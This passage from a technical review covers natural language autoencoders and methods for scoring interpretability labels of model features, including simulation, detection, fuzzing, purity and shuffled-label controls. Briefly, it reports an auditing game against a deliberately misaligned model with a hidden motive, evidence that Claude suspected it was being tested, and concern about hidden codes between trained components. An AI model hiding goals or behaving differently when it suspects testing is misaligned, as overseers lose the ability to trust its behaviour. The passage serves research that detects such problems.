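Minimizing the error does not require readable English. At first the verbalizer produced nonsense, because it had never been given a late-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read the text before each activation and wrote what a model might be "thinking about" at that point. This brought the explained variance to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. An added penalty also helped keep the text readable.

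The descriptions became more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain. Scores rose for all three Claude models they studied, although some gains were small (83% to 86% on one test). Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French barely worsened the reconstruction, so the descriptions probably did not contain a hidden code shared by the two parts.

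Editing the text can also change what the model does. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, changed related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. At sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and usually ended on "mouse" or "house", though only about half of the attempts worked well.

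The most practical evidence comes from an auditing game in which an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its descriptions may reflect information in its own weights as well as in the activation.

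### Good reconstruction with wrong descriptions

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text. For a passage about Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these errors stayed about as frequent during training, while the quality of the writing fell. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be right. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

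Anyone can catch a description's errors about the text by checking the text, but claims about the model's beliefs are harder to check. Anthropic's descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested in 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce this rate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that these measurements also fit a simpler explanation, in which the activations merely register artificial wording or benchmark formatting.

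A description can be false and still let the reconstructor find the right activation, just as an account number identifies a customer without describing them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in an artificial setting where the truth was known. When the describing model and the reconstructor were trained together, they came to rely on false wording as a code that carried information only between the two of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own systems, but paraphrasing would not expose a false claim whose meaning survives the paraphrase.

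*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Anurin, who found that the natural language autoencoders released for open models mostly summarise their input, with many invented quotations. It also describes a similar system by Chalnev. The text from that system could be used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes on the same activations were still better classifiers.

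The clearest evidence that descriptions can become less useful while reconstruction improves comes from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026). The researchers trained twelve systems on Qwen3-8B, using four recipes. Scores on every test rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, scores for identifying a secret word the model was hiding and a concept the researchers had injected kept rising for most of training. Scores for identifying the period of a book and the method behind a mathematical answer fell, even though reconstruction was still improving. Testing the descriptions is therefore a better way to decide when to stop training than relying on explained variance alone.

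Some of the changes helped. The verbalizer got better at finding information from early layers when it received activations from 28 layers instead of one. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones for the last 50 rounds of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. Doing this throughout training had made the descriptions vague, presumably because a vague claim is hard to prove false.

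The remaining obstacle is the amount of compute required. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 graphics cards, or 576 card-hours. The verbalizer then writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of many neighbouring activations instead. This worked well for invented facts, which were detectable throughout the passage, but averaging obscured the secret word because it showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply. By contrast, a feature label costs a fraction of a cent, only has to be written once, and applies to every token where the feature fires.

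## Scoring labels by prediction

A good label lets a reader who has never seen the feature predict how it will behave on new text. In most scoring methods, the scorer gets the label and text that the explainer has not seen, then makes a prediction that researchers can check.

A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers every text that activates the feature, but low precision because it also covers many texts that don't. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall. Some scoring methods detect one of these faults much better than the other.

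### Simulation

In simulation, which OpenAI used for its neuron labels in 2023, the scorer reads the label and a text and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, usually from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true strengths a and the predicted strengths p,

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²),

where the sums run over tokens and the bars mark averages. A perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.

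Suppose feature 4021, the wine feature from the labelling example, has strengths of 0, 0, 0 and 8 on the four words "two glasses of Bordeaux". If the scorer predicts 0, 0, 0 and 4, the correlation is 1, because correlation ignores scale. If it also predicts 4 for "glasses", the correlation falls to 0.58.

The scorer can write out its predictions token by token, which is slow. Researchers can instead get all the predictions from a single pass, but this requires the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its own prompt. Paulo and colleagues note that the companies behind the best closed models did not provide these probabilities.

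Because simulation takes a lot of compute, researchers usually run it on a small sample that combines the texts where the feature fires most strongly with random ones. Simulation on such a sample is poor at detecting labels that are too broad. A scorer that marks every "stop" will still get a high correlation, because the sample contains hardly any uses of "stop" where the feature does not fire.

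### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the scorer gets a label and five texts in random order, and identifies which texts activate the feature. It doesn't have to identify the token responsible, so the task is easier than simulation and suits smaller models. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating texts per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 texts that didn't activate it.

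The usual score is accuracy or balanced accuracy. Some researchers, including van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, instead rank the texts by the scorer's confidence and report the AUROC, so two "detection scores" are not always comparable. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that a single feature's score can change a lot with the sample of texts.

In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the scorer classifies whether all the marked tokens fit the label. In some texts the marks are on the tokens where the feature fires, and in the rest they are on other tokens. EleutherAI's first version used 50 correctly marked texts and 20 wrongly marked ones. A scorer that approved every text would have had an accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. The difference matters because the scorer, Llama-3 70B, detected almost none of the wrong marks.

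Neither method tests whether a label predicts how strongly the feature fires. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose showing the scorer three texts with low, medium and high activation and asking it to rank them. The score is the share of trials in which the scorer ranks all three correctly, so random guessing would score 1/6 on average.

They tested this on 80 synthetic features by comparing each correct label with one that swapped medium and high activation. The ranking test scored the correct label higher for all 80 features, a version of simulation did so for 67, and detection- and fuzzing-style tests did so for at most 22. The low counts for detection and fuzzing are unsurprising, because both labels described the feature as firing on the same inputs.

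On more than 600 real dictionaries, the scorer ranked 62% of trials correctly for the quarter of features with the largest share of the total activation, and 64% for the rest. So the features that account for most of an activation have slightly worse labels.

### Choosing the silent texts

Suppose we use detection to compare two labels for feature 4021, with 20 activating texts and 20 silent ones. Given the label "food and drink", the scorer classifies 19 of the activating texts correctly but only 12 of the silent ones, because it wrongly marks several texts about beer and cheese as activating. The balanced accuracy is (0.95 + 0.60)/2 = 0.775. Given "wines and grapes", the scorer misses three activating texts about corks and bottles but classifies 19 of the silent ones correctly, so the balanced accuracy is (0.85 + 0.95)/2 = 0.90.

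This result depends on which silent texts we chose. Suppose ten were random, ten were near misses, and the scorer made all its mistakes on the near misses. If its error rates stay the same, other mixtures give the following scores.

| Silent texts | "Food and drink" | "Wines and grapes" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random | 0.975 | 0.925 |
| 10 random, 10 near misses | 0.775 | 0.90 |
| 20 near misses | 0.575 | 0.875 |

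With random texts alone, the broad label wins.

When a label is scored, the texts on which the feature doesn't fire are usually chosen at random. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features fire in less than 0.1% of the data, so these texts will rarely contain the token the feature responds to. They therefore rarely show whether the feature fires on that token everywhere or only in certain contexts.

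EleutherAI tried using text that activates similar features as near misses, but put the results in an appendix because it had not fully accounted for similar features activating on the same text. Anyone using this method should check that the feature being tested does not activate on each near miss.

People can take the same kind of test. For *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators read a label and chose which of two texts activated the feature. With the best labelling method, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 out of 50 features, while guessing would average 25.

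### Rare features need a strict formula

A label, like a probe, may score well on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples and still give mostly false alarms in ordinary use. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) shows how serious this can be. The study replaced the encoder of a transcoder for one layer of Pythia-160M with a language model that read the labels. The transcoder had 32,768 features, 32 of them active on each token. For each of 10,000 texts, the language model, Llama 3 8B, predicted from each label how strongly that feature fired on the last token.

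If the scorer were right about 99% of the silent features, it would still wrongly predict that about 330 were active, ten times the number that really are. It was right about only about 80%, which implies more than 6,500 false positives per token. Even after Paulo and Belrose adjusted the predictions so that each feature fired about as often as it really does, the model's loss was about as high as when they replaced the layer's output with zeros. Llama 3 8B is a weak scorer by today's standards, and a better one would probably make fewer mistakes. But it would have to be right about more than 99.9% of silent features to keep false positives below the number of active features.

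The choice of formula also affects whether such errors show up in the score. Suppose a feature fires on 10 of 100,000 texts, and a label matches those 10 and 10 others. Balanced accuracy is 0.99995, although precision is only 0.5. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.67, which reflects the false positives much better.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 formulas for scoring labels on image and language models. They started with the correct marking of which inputs contain a neuron's concept. They then either deleted half the positive marks, to imitate a label that is too narrow, or added random positive marks until there were twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable formula should score the altered marking lower than the correct one in nearly every case. The table shows how often five of the formulas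 did so.

| Formula | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, top and random texts | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, representative texts | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |

The formulas researchers most often use for detection and simulation therefore tend to miss broad labels. Switching to F1 is not enough, because in the example above a scorer would still have to read about 100,000 representative texts to find the 20 that matter. Testing on near misses instead requires fewer texts, but the resulting score does not measure the label's precision on ordinary text.

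### Embedding and surprisal

Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. A small embedding model turns the label and each text into vectors, and the texts are ranked by their cosine similarity to the label. The score is the AUROC of this ranking. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model did not do significantly better.

Surprisal scoring tests whether the label makes the text easier to predict. A language model computes the log-probability of each text x twice, once after the label and once after the stock description "Various unrelated sentences". The label's value for that text is

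ln p(x | label) − ln p(x | stock description).

For example, if the label "wine" raises the log-probability of a text from −60 to −52, the text's value is 8. The label's score is again the AUROC, with texts ranked by this value. The scorer processes each text twice but doesn't generate any text.

### Purity and newly written text

Purity starts from the texts that fit the label and measures how well the feature's activations pick them out. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, compute it in four steps:

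1. Draw natural texts from both the highest activations and lower levels.
2. Ask the scorer to rate how clearly each text expresses the label, as 0, 1 or 2, and drop the texts rated 1.
3. Sort the remaining texts by the feature's activation, highest first.
4. Calculate the average precision, Σ(rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁)pⱼ, where rⱼ and pⱼ are the recall and precision after the first j texts.

If the sorted ratings are 2, 0, 2, 2, precision at the three texts that fit is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and purity is the average of these, 0.81. Purity would be 1 if the text that doesn't fit came last. A low score usually means that the feature also fires strongly on something the label doesn't cover.

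Dropping the middle ratings is sensible because scorers disagree about them. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as GPT-4o for 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79% of those it rated 2, but only 45% of those it rated 1.

A label can score well on simulation but poorly on purity. Puri and colleagues examined published labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose developers had optimised them for simulation. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores had lower purity than the full set.

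They also measured clarity by having the scorer write new texts from the label. If these texts activate the feature more than random ones do, the label contains enough information to reproduce the pattern. The score is |2 × AUROC − 1|, so guessing gives 0. One feature fired on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was only "belt". Its purity was high, presumably because few of the natural texts mentioned other belts, but its clarity was low because new sentences about belts did not activate it.

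However, clarity favours narrow labels, even when they miss some of the text that activates the feature. For the label "'stop' after 'don't'", every text the scorer writes would activate the feature, but none would show that "won't stop" does too. Clarity is best used with a test on natural text.

### Intervention scoring

All these methods test how well a label predicts what activates a feature, not how the feature affects the model, a limit OpenAI acknowledged in its original work. A neuron that fires on full stops could cause the model to capitalise the next word or help it count sentences, and a label about full stops would fit both. When *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested OpenAI's labels, even those with the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

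Intervention scoring measures whether changing the feature changes the output in the way the label describes. Paulo and colleagues did this as follows:

1. Take 30 texts that activate the feature, and cut each one off at the first token where it fires.
2. Have the model continue each text by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened.
3. Ask a scorer how probable the label is as a description of what each text contains more of than usual.

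The score is the average of

ln p(label | text with the change) − ln p(label | text without it).

A score of 3 means that the change makes the label about 20 times as probable, because e³ ≈ 20.

A strong enough intervention on a feature can make a model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe but not very informative. The researchers therefore compared features at equal intervention strengths, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention.

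At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, labels for dictionary features scored significantly higher than labels for random directions or labels shuffled among features. Many features with low fuzzing scores had high intervention scores, and the correlation between the two scores was slightly negative. For instance, the feature that promotes words about reputation had an ordinary label with a detection score of only 0.6. Almost all features in early layers had low intervention scores, probably because many later layers process the change before it reaches the output.

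However, the fuzzing and intervention scores were for different labels. The labels for intervention scoring came from the tokens each feature promoted, so the comparison shows that some features are easier to describe by their outputs, but not how well ordinary labels predict those outputs.

Puri and colleagues' version, faithfulness, is closer to testing that. They change the feature by several amounts and have a scorer judge what share of the outputs express the label. If R₀ is the share with the feature set to zero and R is the highest share across the changes, the score is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), or 0 if R is lower than R₀. For example, a rise from 10% to 28% gives 0.18/0.90 = 0.2. Labels written from activating text averaged 0.17 for dictionary features in Gemma-2-2B and 0.01 for its neurons. Most labels of this kind are therefore of little use for predicting what steering with the feature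 will do.

### What each method costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 labels on 100 texts each, at prices from around 2024.

| Method | Input tokens per label | Output tokens per label | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, single pass | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
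| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

(The single-pass figure for Claude is hypothetical, because its provider didn't give access to the necessary probabilities.)

Embedding scoring needs about 4,000 input tokens per label and costs about $50 for all 100,000. At these prices, running detection with Llama on a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $96. Purity requires one rating per text, so it should cost roughly as much as detection on the same number of texts. Intervention scoring is harder to price, because much of the work is running the model under study and searching for the right strength for each feature.

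### How well the methods agree

Paulo and colleagues tested their methods mainly on dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the Gemma dictionary with 131,000 features, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 on both for random labels. Both medians fell to 0.70 with a less capable scorer, Llama 3.1 8B instead of the 70B version, so scores from different scorers aren't directly comparable.

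To see whether the methods agree, they scored 800 labels from four layers of Gemma with all five input-based methods they had tested. The table shows the Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two methods rank the labels.

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
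| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing and simulation both test labels on individual tokens, while embedding and surprisal test them on whole texts, which probably explains most of this pattern. Detection also tests labels on whole texts, but its scores agree with fuzzing scores about as well as simulation scores do.

Disagreements between scores can show what is wrong with a label. One label described verbs that connect a subject with further details, often in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised marked verbs such as "is", but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs occur in almost any text. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because it didn't specify which part of the address activates the feature.

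The researchers also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted about 700 texts, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). The correlation between each method's scores and these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. Fuzzing may have an advantage because the top rating also depends on whether the label fits the active tokens.

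Running both detection and fuzzing seems best for most purposes. They take far less compute than simulation, their scores match human judgments about as well or better, and they have different weaknesses. Embedding scores are good enough for a quick first pass over a large dictionary.

### Scoring a feature without a label

A low score could mean that the feature has no clear pattern, or that the explainer failed to describe one. To separate these cases, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) leaves out the label. In its main test, intruder detection, a person or a model sees five short texts. Four activate the feature and have the active tokens marked. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and has random tokens marked. The score is how often the evaluator identifies the intruder, and guessing gives 20%.

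The two researchers took the test on 105 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the other texts came from the top tenth of the activation range. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83. This is higher than any of the correlations between label scores and human ratings, but here the people and the model were doing the same task. Weaker models can't replace people in this test, since Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time.

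In a variant of the test, all five texts activate the feature, but the intruder comes from a different part of the activation range than the other four. When four texts came from the top tenth and the intruder from the bottom tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. With one strong example among four weak ones, it did so only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. The strong examples apparently have more in common with one another than the weak ones do, so the intruder is easier to find when the other four texts are strong examples.

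Paulo and Belrose also offer a cheaper method, example embedding scoring. An embedding model turns the texts into vectors, and a new text q gets the value

(average similarity of q to texts of its own kind) − (average similarity of q to texts of the other kind),

where the two kinds are activating and silent. These values are then used to compute an AUROC. The scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human intruder scores, but only after further training of the embedding model. Before that, the correlation was 0.42. The training data came only from features whose labels had scored above 0.7 on fuzzing and detection, so the method isn't entirely independent of labels.

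Comparing a feature's intruder score with its detection score helps in deciding how to improve its label. If people or models can easily find the intruder but the label scores poorly on detection, the feature has a pattern that a better explainer may be able to describe. If both scores are low, another label based on the input is unlikely to help, and it makes more sense to look at the feature's effect on the output. A high intruder score doesn't show how specific the pattern is, because the intruders are not chosen to be near misses. A feature for Bordeaux and a feature for all wine could both get a perfect score.

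## Checking that a score depends on the label

A label's score should be high because the label is good. But the code that builds a scoring test can leave clues that could let a scorer tell activating texts from silent ones without using the label. A score may also change when someone repeats the test with other texts, and a label that scores well every time can still be wrong about what the feature does.

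### A rule that only counts marks

Neuronpedia stores the results of fuzzing tests for many features of a GPT-2 dictionary. Each test has 20 texts that activate the feature and five that don't. Every text has some marked tokens, and the scorer judges whether those tokens fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reran the code that builds these tests and found that it marks tokens differently in the two kinds of text.

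Here is how the code would treat two invented texts for feature 4021, the wine feature:

1. In "two glasses of red Bordeaux with the lamb", the feature has a strength of 2 on "glasses", 5 on "red", 27 on "Bordeaux" and 1 on "lamb". Four tokens are active.
2. The code marks every token with at least 0.3 times the text's highest strength. The cut-off is 0.3 × 27 = 8.1, so it marks only "Bordeaux".
3. To decide how many tokens to mark in the silent texts, the code averages the number of active tokens over the activating texts and rounds up. If the average is 3.4, every silent text gets four marks.
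4. In the silent text "the morning flight to Oslo left an hour late", the code marks four tokens at random, perhaps "morning", "to", "an" and "late".

A rule that answers "no" to every text with four marks and "yes" to all others gets both texts right without using the label, so it would give the same answers if the label were "tax law". The number of marks differs because the code counts weakly active tokens when it marks silent texts but leaves them unmarked in activating texts. In the real tests, silent texts had 3.6 marks on average and activating texts had 1.9.

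Across 1,001 stored tests of 500 random features, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels. Its only errors were on roughly 6% of the activating texts, those that happened to have the same number of marks as the silent texts.

The rule has one unfair advantage, which is that it uses the number of marks in the silent texts. Another rule does not need that number and returns "yes" whenever a text has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the test. It scored 0.905. Chen had devised this rule after seeing the data, so Chen then tested it, without changing it, on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. An even simpler rule uses only one text at a time and returns "yes" if the marks form a single unbroken span. It scored 0.913 on the new features. On the 27 tests available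 for Gemma-2-2B, however, neither of these last two rules clearly beat the language models.

### Clues from position and order

Neuronpedia's activating texts for GPT-2 are 17-token excerpts cut around the token where the feature fires most strongly. In 91% of them, that token is the ninth, the middle one. In a simulation test, a rule that ignores the label and predicts 1 for the ninth token and 0 elsewhere gets an average correlation of 0.732. Chen also ran two scorers with the real labels on 49 of the features: Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.39, and Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, reached 0.48. A small model that Chen trained on such excerpts without labels did 83% as well as the same model trained with labels.

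The middle token is a clue in fuzzing too. Answering "yes" whenever the middle (ninth) token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979. This score is partly an accident of the code, which resets its random number generator before marking each silent text. The marks therefore keep landing in the same places, and almost never on the ninth token. If the places were random, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear.

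Other software has similar faults. The current version of EleutherAI's Delphi always marks the same position in a silent text, and only 4% of activating texts have a mark there. A rule based on that position scored 0.978. Detection tests show the texts without marks, so these rules don't apply to them.

The mix of strongly activating and random texts in OpenAI's simulation tests is another clue. A scorer can do fairly well by guessing which texts are which, even if it has no idea which tokens matter. Chen separates the two skills by splitting the correlation into two parts:

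r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

Here r_w is the correlation after subtracting each text's own average, and r_b is the correlation between the averages. η is the score from predicting each text's true average at every one of its tokens, and η̂ is the corresponding number for the scorer's predictions. The first term is the part of the score that comes from picking the right tokens within a text, and the second is the part that comes from picking the right texts.

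On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, η was 0.288 on average, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. A scorer given each text's true average, but no information about individual tokens, would therefore have scored well above GPT-4. No real scorer has those averages, and a good label should get credit for identifying the right texts. But a total of 0.160 is no evidence that a scorer can find the right tokens, so it makes sense to report the first term separately.

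### Shuffled labels

A clue can be present without scorers using it. The most direct check is a shuffled-label control, which gives each feature another feature's label but keeps the texts, marks and order the same. If the score stays high, it can't depend on the label.

Chen ran this control on new simulation tests for 49 features, using 64-token excerpts with the strongest token at a random position. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.194 and 0.019. In a detection test on 50 features, Jev's balanced accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.504 with shuffled labels. These scorers clearly used the labels, but none of these results come from the stored fuzzing tests.

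A shuffled-label control can miss a scorer that combines the label with a clue. Suppose a scorer answers "yes" only if the label fits and the ninth token has a mark. With the wrong label it answers "no" to everything, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, and it appears to rely only on the label. Gemini 2.0 Flash may do something like this. In the stored tests, it accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked. Those texts might be harder, but for Llama-3.1-70B the difference was only 4 points, which could be chance. Neither model rejected activating texts for having as many marks as the non-activating texts.

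A better test therefore removes the clues as well. Chen gave each silent text the marks of an activating text of the same length, which brought both the counting rule and the middle-token rule down to about 0.5. Llama-3.1-70B's average score changed by 0.001. Gemma 3 27B, which replaced the retired Gemini model, did slightly better than before. So the clues had not noticeably inflated Llama's scores, and the gap between 0.969 and 0.838 reflects a flaw in the test more than the scorer's use of the clues.

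These results also do not show that published rankings of features are wrong. Jev ranked features similarly on the centred excerpts and on the new ones (a Spearman correlation of 0.73). Its scores were higher on the centred excerpts, but a further experiment found that this was because those excerpts were shorter. For two Gemma-2-9B dictionaries of different sizes, removing the mark clues changed the gap between their scores by only 0.004 with Llama as the scorer. However, Chen's test for distorted rankings may not be sensitive enough to rule out a problem. When Chen planted a clue in the texts for half of the features, the test detected no distortion in 200 trials, apparently because the clue raised scores without changing their order much.

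### Repeating the test

A score that depends on the label can still depend on much else. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with dictionaries for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They scored between about 160 and 270 features per experiment by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, and changed one thing at a time:

- The text collection: a broad mixture called the Pile, web pages from C4, Wikipedia or computer code.
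- The random draw: five separate draws of ten texts from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly, with a new label written from each draw.
- The explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- The wording: the original label or one of three paraphrases.

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features).

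The variance between features measures how much their typical scores differ, and the variance within features measures how much one feature's score moves when the test changes. Suppose typical scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. If each feature's own scores also have a standard deviation of 0.1, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5. If each feature's own scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 instead, the ICC is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, and most of the apparent difference between two features is noise. By a common convention, values above 0.75 are good and values below 0.5 are poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when a feature's scores are no closer to one another than to other features' scores.

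The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

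Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that detection is the steadiest score overall and fuzzing the least reliable. Detection stays consistent when the explainer or the wording changes, but its ICC between random draws is still poor. Scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. A low ICC is less of a concern between different kinds of text, such as code and encyclopedia articles, because a feature may behave differently in each.

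They also compared three types of sparse autoencoder: ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The type accounted for at most 3% of the variation in scores in seven of the eight combinations of model and scoring method. The exception was detection on Apertus, where the paper gives 11% in one place and 15% in another. The four choices about the test accounted for the rest. So if two papers report different label scores for two types of autoencoder, the difference may come from the tests.

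The ten best-labelled features also changed from draw to draw, so a top-10 list from a single test is mostly luck. With simulation, detection or purity, two top-10 lists shared about one feature or none, little more than two random lists would. With fuzzing, the overlap was 6.2 times chance on Pythia and 4.5 times chance on Apertus, but that was still only two or three features.

The same label can get different scores. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced the label "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", with simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The detection score was 0.65 in every draw.

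Some of this instability may be specific to the study. Average simulation scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws on Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 on Apertus, and the draws ranked in the same order on both models. Independent random draws should give nearly equal averages over so many features, so something about each draw probably affected all features alike. Such a shift lowers the ICC but would not by itself change the top-10 lists. Average fuzzing scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores this close to chance contain little signal to reproduce, and fuzzing might give more consistent scores in a version that works better, such as the one Paulo and colleagues used.

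### High scores for wrong labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied a stricter test to some of the labels OpenAI was most confident in, using a sample of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers checked whether the neuron fired on those words and phrases. They also searched a large body of text for words and phrases that activated the neuron but did not fit the label.

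On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that fit its label. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The label covered an average of 50% of the phrases on which the neuron fired, though this figure depends partly on how many phrases of each kind were in the test.

Simulation tends to miss labels that are too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five texts where the neuron fired most strongly and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, the label can get a perfect score even though it is wrong about "2001".

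The researchers also tested whether neurons had the causal role their labels implied, by swapping activations between prompts. For a neuron with a label about years, the swap could work like this:

1. Give the model "The year after 1985 is" and save the neuron's activation at one token.
2. Give it "The year after 2000 is", but replace the neuron's activation at the same position with the saved one.
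3. Check whether the answer changes from 2001 to 1986.

If the neuron represents the year, intervening on it should change the model's answer. The researchers found no evidence that neurons played the roles their labels described. The test is demanding for a single neuron because a model may well represent the year across many neurons.

Asking people to judge labels can hide the same mistakes. A common method is to show them the strongest examples and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this measures only recall. In their example, a neuron sees pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and fires on the three pets. The label "animal" fits every picture on which the neuron fires, so it scores as well as the correct label, "pet". Intersection over union is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number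 that do at least one of these. It gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. People can tell that "pet" is better than "animal" only if they also see examples on which the neuron does not fire.

Puri and colleagues' FADE helps identify what kind of mistake a label contains, because it reports separate scores. If purity is high but clarity is low, the label has probably left out a condition, as the label "belt" did for a feature that responds to "under someone's belt". If clarity is high but purity is low, text that fits the label activates the feature, but so does something the label doesn't mention. If both are high but faithfulness is low, the label describes the input well but is poor at predicting the effect of steering with the feature.

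### Label scores and steering

If dictionaries with better labels also steered better, people could choose a dictionary for steering by its label scores. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) on 90 dictionaries for three models, covering five types of sparse autoencoder and L0 values from about 50 to 820. For each dictionary, they measured how accurately a judge model could use the labels in a detection test. They then steered with 100 of the dictionary's features, and a judge gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

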